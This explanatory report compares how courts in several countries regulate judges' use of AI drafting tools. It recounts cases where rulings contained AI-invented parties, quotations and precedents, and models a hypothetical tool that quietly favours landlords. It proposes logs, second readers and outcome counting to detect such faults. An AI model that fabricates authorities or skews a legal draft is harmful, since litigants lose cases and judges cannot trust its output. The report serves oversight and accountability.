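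Under several texts, judges should also watch for bias. The English guidance refers them to the *Equal Treatment Bench Book*, a manual on treating people fairly in court. The Judicial Council of California's model policy requires users to review output for biased, offensive or harmful content and correct it. Such a review can catch a demeaning phrase about a tenant, but a single draft would not reveal that the tool favors the landlord in, say, 60% of cases that could reasonably go either way.

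Judges also need to know what to look for. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% of the US federal judges surveyed either had not been offered AI training or did not know whether any was offered. Of those offered training, 73.8% attended.

### Tools that courts build or require

When a court builds its own tool, or requires judges to use one, it makes choices that a vendor would otherwise make. Brazil's resolution applies the same risk categories to these tools as to commercial ones. Under its annex, supporting text for a judicial decision is low-risk if the judge supervises it, produces the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. Software that reaches a conclusion about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk.

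The same tool can therefore fall into either category. If a judge at the Superior Court of Justice tells STJ Logos to draft a dismissal of an appeal and gives the reasons, the draft looks low-risk. If a chamber's standing command makes the software propose the result, the draft looks high-risk, and the court must publish an impact assessment, audit the software regularly and monitor it continuously. The category should depend on the command, but the resolution makes courts classify "solutions", which suggests whole products.

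Chinese courts have gone furthest in building software into their ordinary work, under a programme called smart courts. Since July 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, including when clear rules are lacking and when a case goes to their own court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges. Judges should normally follow any guiding case they find, meaning one that the Supreme People's Court has selected as a model, and can use other similar cases for reference. When a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its reasons whether it followed that case.

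A second opinion, issued in December 2022, endorses software that suggests similar cases, helps write judgments and warns when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. Under this opinion, AI may never replace the judge's decision, its results are only for reference, and users may stop using it at any time. These protections may be weak in practice. A judge can ignore a warning, but if her supervisors also see it, following the usual pattern is safer for her.

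Software that warns when a ruling departs from a court's usual practice can't tell whether that practice is sound. If the court's judges have all undervalued a tenant's defence, a ruling that gives it proper weight will trigger the warning.

Pakistan's Supreme Court considered ChatGPT and JudgeGPT in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025). Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah accepted that such tools can help with research and drafting, but held that they must not replace a judge's reasoning. He recommended that the country's judicial policy committee and law commission prepare guidelines. The judgment does not set a test for bias or specify what JudgeGPT's hidden system prompt may contain, leaving both to whoever writes the guidelines and runs the software.

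### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates products according to the risk of their intended use. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This covers most of what a drafting tool does, even if a judge reviews every word.

The Act's introductory notes exclude purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or handling communication between staff. Article 6(3) adds a wider exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence a decision. A system may qualify if it does one of the following:

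- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person reviews it properly;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them from their personal data. A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and supplies it under its own name, must document its reasons for claiming the exemption. Vendors have an incentive to describe a drafting tool as preparatory.

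If no exemption applies, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Its overseers must be able to recognise automation bias. The provider must also check the training and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A court that uses the system must follow its instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

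Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because a judge could ask it about a case. But an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. A court that adds a system prompt, templates and a collection of rulings to a commercial model could therefore take on obligations it had expected the vendor to meet.

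The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments move the date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that public authorities are already using by that date have until August 2030 to comply, so a court that starts using one early could wait years for the full protection.

### Three tasks on the line between assisting and deciding

The eviction case shows how well the distinction between assisting and deciding works. The table applies three sets of rules to three requests a judge might make. The EU entries are a reading of the Act's wording, since EU courts have not yet interpreted it.

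| Task | Quebec | Brazil | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the evidence | Allowed if strictly descriptive and free of identifying details | Low risk | Exempt if it is truly preparatory |
| Write the ruling after the judge has decided | Not allowed | Low risk if it follows her instructions | Exempt for polishing her text, doubtful for writing reasons |
| Write the ruling before she has decided | Not allowed | High risk if it applies the law to the facts | High risk |

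Most rules treat summarising evidence as assistance. Quebec's guidelines are the most careful. They separate descriptive selection, which reports what someone said, when and in what order, from normative selection, which picks out what is relevant, decisive or credible, and they reserve normative selection for the judge.

But any short summary of the eviction file involves choosing whether to mention the telephone calls or the earlier arrears. A complete chronology or an index of every document is closer to pure description but saves less time. The English rule addresses this problem because a judge who reads the file herself can use a summary to find things again. With a 5,000-page transcript, though, the summary helps her little unless she skips some of the reading, and then she depends on what it includes. A short summary of disputed evidence is therefore closer to deciding the case than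 most rules treat it as being.

**Drafting after the judge has ruled.** If a judge has already decided to dismiss a landlord's claim and tells the software to write the order, the software can no longer change who wins. That removes the most serious danger, so Brazil's low-risk category is reasonable and Quebec's ban looks strict.

The reasons in a draft ruling still matter after the judge has decided the result. The stated reason could be that any overstated sum makes a notice defective, or that this notice misled this tenant. Under the first reason, a landlord who overstates the rent by $5 would also lose. Other judges may follow whichever reason the court publishes, and a tool that searches the court's rulings may repeat it. The judge should therefore supply the main reason as well as the result.

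Writing an opinion is also a check on the decision. American judges sometimes change their minds because an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot give honest reasons for the result they first preferred. A language model removes this check. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the same model produced plausible analysis for opposite results, so a fluent draft is no evidence that the judge's decision was right.

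When an AI tool drafts a decision before the judge has ruled, it proposes the outcome. If the judge reads the draft, checks the citations and signs, she has met the usual duties to review, verify and take responsibility. Formally, the software only assisted her. But she may have ordered an eviction that she would have refused if she had started without a draft.

Brazil's resolution comes closest to covering this, because it treats software that applies the law to the facts as high-risk even when a judge makes the final decision. But it classifies tasks that merely prepare for a high-risk one as low-risk, so a court could avoid the high-risk classification by describing a first draft as preparation.

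A rule that the judge must decide before the software drafts would be easier to enforce than a rule that the software must not "decide". The court could block the tool from drafting an order in an open case until the judge has entered the result and her main reason. Brazil already requires courts to log automatically when generative AI helps to write a decision. If the log also recorded when the judge entered her result, an auditor could check whether she did so before the AI began drafting. A judge could still ask another chatbot for advice beforehand, so the block would only reduce the problem.

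The order matters less when the law is settled, as it was for most of the requirements in the Los Angeles debt cases. The US interim guidance partly reflects this difference by recommending extreme caution with "novel legal questions". But a judge might not think of an old question as novel, even if it is still unsettled, like the one about defective notices.

### Which rules address lean

Rules against discrimination generally protect characteristics such as race, sex or religion, and being a landlord or tenant is not that kind of characteristic. A tool that treated every racial group alike could therefore pass an ordinary discrimination test even if it favoured landlords by ten percentage points in open cases.

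Brazil's rules go somewhat beyond this. Courts must validate their tools continuously and report periodically on how the tools affect fair and impartial judging. If a court finds discriminatory bias that it cannot remove, it must stop using the tool. A Brazilian court could reasonably read the duty to report on impartiality as covering a lean towards landlords. But the resolution sets no limit on the size of such a lean, and it calls for audits before use only "whenever possible".

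The EU AI Act's duty to look for biases that harm fundamental rights could cover an AI's tendency to favour one side, because parties have a right to an impartial tribunal. However, the Act does not mention such a tendency in disputes between ordinary parties. England's position statement promises "robust testing", but Rose reports that the pilots have examined reliability, the amount of human checking, sensitive material and operational safeguards, none of which would reveal whether the AI favours one side.

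A short, direct rule could require a court to have its own judges and the tool decide the same set of open cases, and to publish how often each side won. None of the rules compared here requires this.

| Rules | Do they address lean? | What they require or advise |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Partly | Continuous validation, reports on impartial judging, withdrawal if discriminatory bias persists |
| EU AI Act | Partly, from December 2027 | Checks for bias that harms fundamental rights, and an assessment by the court |
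| China | Partly | Unbiased tools, and warnings when a ruling departs from similar cases |
| UNESCO | Partly, as advice | Assessment of effects on human rights, and audits |
| England and Wales | No specific test | Approved tools, human review, awareness of bias |
| California | No | Accuracy, confidentiality, responsibility, correction of visibly biased output |
| New York | No | Permitted models, confidentiality, human judgement, awareness of bias |
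| Quebec | No | Limits on tasks, verification, confidentiality, responsibility |
| US federal courts | No | Verification, security, responsibility, caution with novel questions |
| Kerala | No | Approved tools, verification, records of use |
| Pakistan's Supreme Court | No | Human decision-making, with guidelines to follow |

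## Finding and correcting faults after a ruling

Few courts check an AI tool for bias before adopting it, so most faults are found after a judge has signed a decision. In the known cases, the fault was an invented party, quotation or precedent, and people outside the judge's office reported it.

### Two federal orders from the summer of 2025

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to the judge: statements attributed to the defendants that they said they had never made, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited for them, and cases whose outcomes were misstated. The lawyers did not mention AI,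 according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion and issued a corrected one in late August, again refusing to dismiss the case.

In his reply to the inquiry, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His office had banned this only by word of mouth, and he has since put the ban in writing.

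On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order and removed the first version from public view. The state then asked him to explain the errors and preserve both versions (Mealey's, *Defendants Want Court's Explanation For Error-Riddled Order*, 2025). He ruled that the court had no duty to explain, according to *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025).

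In October, after Grassley asked for an explanation, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to prepare an early draft, and that someone had filed the draft by mistake before the usual review.

A year later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since granted and ordered a new judge for the case. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that even the corrected order cited a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, but it stayed in the order for over a year afterwards. The appeal judges imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. They also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so the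 invented material was only part of the reason for the result. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

An Oklahoma judge has also admitted issuing citations that AI made up, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

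### Invented authorities in Quebec

In March 2026 the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec fraud judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*

A court has ruled in a second Quebec case, which concerned an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose in place of a judge. In August 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, he decided a healthcare dispute in favour of a public health authority, relying only on irrelevant or invented sources. The association on the other side asked the Superior Court to annul the award. The court did so in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal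 Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, explains that the court relied on the old principle that "he who decides must hear". It did not treat the use of AI as a fault in itself. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to his decision, which they do not get if software in effect decides the case and writes the reasons. The invented sources were the main evidence that this had happened. An arbitrator who delegated just as much but checked every citation would not have left that evidence.

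### Which check finds which fault

| Check | Invented citation | Omitted precedent | One-sided summary | Small lean over thousands of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the parties | Prompts them to look | Prompts them to look | Helps if they see the summary | No |
| Retained prompts and drafts | Show where it came from | Show whether the search found it | Show it, if someone compares it with the file | Only if someone combines many cases |
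| Second reader | Yes, by opening every source | Only by repeating the research | Only by reading the file | No |
| Appeal | Yes, if a party notices | Often, if the loser has a good lawyer | Sometimes | Almost never |
| Judicial discipline | Punishes it if serious, rarely finds it | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Monitoring of outcomes | No | No | No | Yes, with the right data |

### Telling the parties

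Few judges have to tell the parties that they used AI. The US interim guidance suggests only that they consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Quebec's guidelines do not require disclosure either. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) objects that a losing party therefore cannot know how the judge produced the reasons. The losing party's lawyer has to check every citation in case one is false, and a tenant without a lawyer probably won't check any.

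Disclosure can also matter on appeal, because a party who doesn't know that a judge used an AI draft cannot ask the court to examine whether the judge considered the case independently. Lee describes *Cojocaru*, a Canadian case in which a trial judge copied large parts of one side's written argument into his reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a ruling. Appeal courts presume that a judge considered the case independently unless a reasonable person would conclude otherwise. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too confident, because a judge who corrected and adopted an AI draft could rely on the same presumption.

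Secrecy also leads to unfounded suspicion. In February 2026 a Fifth Circuit judge, Edith Jones, suggested in a footnote that District Judge Xavier Rodriguez might have used AI improperly in an election case. Zeller, a company lawyer, writes in the editorial *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the article she cited did not support this. Rodriguez, in his own account of testing AI on an election case, says he tried drafting with it only after he had published his ruling. A dated record of his AI use could have settled the matter.

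The main argument against disclosure is the secrecy of deliberations. Judges do not publish their early drafts, their clerks' memos or what they say to one another. Secrecy lets them try out a view and drop it, and disagree frankly with colleagues. A prompt such as "write the best case for eviction" may reveal a view that the judge held for ten minutes. Disclosure would also give every losing party something to complain about, even if the software had only corrected the grammar, and judges who expect such complaints may hide their use of AI. Readers could also soon learn nothing from a general notice. Neals and Wingate both point out that their clerks' citation-checking tools contain AI, so a strict rule would put the same notice on nearly every ruling.

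These are good reasons to keep a judge's prompts private, but they do not apply to the instructions that a court or vendor gives the software for all cases. Publishing the product, the model version, the system prompt and the permitted tasks reveals nothing about any judge's thinking. In an individual case, a short notice is worthwhile when the software proposed the result or wrote part of the reasons. McNall, the British tax judge, published such a notice about his summaries without revealing his deliberations.

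Even full disclosure would do little about a lean, since nobody can see one in a single draft.

### Keeping the prompts and drafts

The Fifth Circuit could examine Wingate's first order only because the state had attached a copy to a later filing, and the appeal judges called themselves "lucky" that it had. Wingate said he removed the order so that nobody would cite it by mistake, and that the clerk's office keeps a copy. Neals gave the same reason for removing his. A court could address this concern by leaving the old version on the public record and marking every page "withdrawn".

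Neither judge's letter includes the prompts or the software's output. With both, an investigator could tell whether the tool invented a declaration or a clerk misread a real one, and whether a precedent is missing because the search did not return it or because the model did not use it. These faults need different repairs, so the record should include the request, the system prompt, the model version, the passages retrieved, the output and the judge's edits.

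A court should seal these records and open them only to its auditors and to an appeal court that has a specific reason to see them. The records could still leak, or judges might avoid the official tool because it keeps a log. By 2024 several Quebec judges were already using AI tools personally "without institutional oversight", according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). If a judge or clerk uses a private account, the only log may belong to the company that runs the tool.

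### A second reader

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a strong check on invented citations because an invented case won't be in the database. For the same reason, David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, asks lawyers for the full decisions they rely on, according to National.

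Both American judges already had several levels of review, but by their account the faulty drafts went through none of them. A filing system that blocks an order until the second reader has approved it would be safer than a policy that people have to remember.

A reader who checks only the attached cases will not notice a missing one. She has to do her own research to find an omitted precedent, preferably before she reads the draft and without the same software. She also has to read the file to assess a summary. Few courts can pay for this in every case, but they could do it for a random sample and for cases in which one side has no lawyer.

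### What an appeal can correct

When a ruling cites an invented case, the evidence is in the ruling. The losing side looks the case up, finds nothing and tells the higher court, which can confirm it in minutes. Nobody has to prove that AI was involved. An appeal can also correct the omission of a precedent, since the losing side's lawyer may know of it. A one-sided summary of the evidence is harder to challenge because appeal courts usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact.

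Correction may come late and may not change who wins. The Fifth Circuit ruled 15 months after Wingate's first order, and Neals reached the same result after he removed the errors.

Appeals may never reveal a small bias in the software. In the housing court described earlier, the software favoured landlords in open cases, and as a result 63 tenants a year lost cases they would otherwise have won. Because these were open cases, an appeal court would find no legal error in the orders. If one tenant in 20 appealed, about three of the 63 cases would reach the higher court. They would arrive months apart, perhaps before different judges, and each ruling would look reasonable. The appeal judges would not see the other 60, and nothing in the three would show that the software had changed the outcome.

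Writing for the Fifth Circuit, Judge Jerry Smith accused the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Only one of the other two judges joined that part of the opinion. Smith inferred the bias from conspicuous misreadings in one case, but a tool with a slight bias would usually not produce misreadings that conspicuous.

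### Discipline and New York's bill

Discipline concerns the judge's conduct and leaves the ruling in place. The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, explained in an order that misconduct under the federal rules does not include an allegation that merely questions whether a ruling was correct. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct (2026) likewise cannot overturn a ruling, and it needs clear and convincing evidence to act against a judge. These limits protect judges from losing parties who would use complaints as a second appeal. They also prevent discipline for most faults in an AI draft, since an omitted precedent, for example, looks like an ordinary legal mistake.

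Much judicial discipline is also private. Michigan's commission resolved 556 grievances in 2025 and disciplined 14 judges privately, according to USA TODAY Network's *Michigan judicial misconduct report details private discipline in 2025* (2026). People with cases before those judges may never learn that they have reason to recheck a ruling.

Law professors said in October 2025 that neither Neals nor Wingate was likely to face discipline, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. By contrast, Axios reports that a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and cancelled a trial after both sides cited invented cases. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told Axios that judges need to be more careful than lawyers because an error in a signed order is "the law".

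State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced New York bill S.10741 on 16 November 2026. The bill would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt "fabricated legal authority" in a ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), the term covers invented sources and seriously false descriptions of real ones, if they could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. A violation would not automatically reverse the ruling.

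Despite its headline, Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) explains that using AI would not in itself be misconduct. The bill also excuses good-faith interpretations and minor errors that a judge can correct quickly without harm. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would weigh how many false authorities there were, whether they affected the result, what checks and training the judge had, and whether she repeated the error or corrected it promptly. On those factors a judge in Neals's position would have a fair defence. One whose corrected order still contained an invented case would have a weaker one. (Both are federal judges, so a state law would not apply to them.)

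The bill was in the Senate's Rules Committee in mid-November and has not become law. Hinchey plans to push for it in the 2027 session. New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year term, and the current term ends in December 2026, so she will have to introduce it again.

Even if the bill passes, it will not cover faults that are harder to find. For example, an eviction order may contain no fabricated authority and accurately describe four real cases for the landlord, but leave out the cases for the tenant.

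### Counting who wins

A court can find a small lean by comparing how often each type of party wins, but yearly totals across all cases are too crude to show it. If landlords in the invented housing court win about half the time, chance can move their overall win rate by about 1.4 percentage points from one year to the next, more than twice the effect of the lean. Among the 900 open cases with AI drafts, chance can move the rate by up to about 4.6 points, while the lean moves it by seven. The court could therefore detect the lean after a year if it had also marked the open cases the year before.

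A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, since landlords may have started to write better notices that year. The court could guard against this by withholding the draft in a random tenth of open cases. With only 90 such cases a year to compare with 810 others, the court would need about five years to have a good chance of detecting a seven-point shift. Ten similar courts using the same tool could pool their cases and have the same chance in six months.

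A court can detect a lean in the drafts faster if judges record a provisional result before they see the draft. Suppose that over a year they switch from the tenant to the landlord in 80 cases and from the landlord to the tenant in 20. If the drafts had no lean, the switches should go each way about equally often. After three months, there would be about 20 switches one way and five the other, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. Judges also change their minds for other reasons, so the court should compare these switches with those in cases where it withheld the draft. Recording a provisional result may also reduce the lean while the court measures it.

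For each case, the court would have to keep:

- the type of each party, such as a company, a private landlord or a tenant, and whether each had a lawyer;
- the defences that the parties raised;
- whether the judge marked the question as open before any draft appeared;
- the product, model version and system prompt;
- the judge's provisional result, the result the draft proposed and the final order, with times;
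- any appeal and its result.

The court can publish totals from these records without revealing any judge's provisional views. The totals should separate tenants with lawyers from those without.

A shift in outcomes is a reason to investigate. If tenants start to win more often, the software may be biased towards them, or it may be finding valid defences that judges used to miss. Someone has to read a sample of the cases to tell which.

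Yearly totals also cannot identify the people a lean has harmed. They might show that about 63 tenants lost because of the software, but not which ones, since any tenant who lost might also have lost before a careful judge without it. A record of provisional results narrows the search to the 80 cases in which the judge first favoured the tenant and then signed an order for the landlord. The court could have another judge review those files, but unless it checks every few months, most of the tenants will have missed the deadline to appeal.
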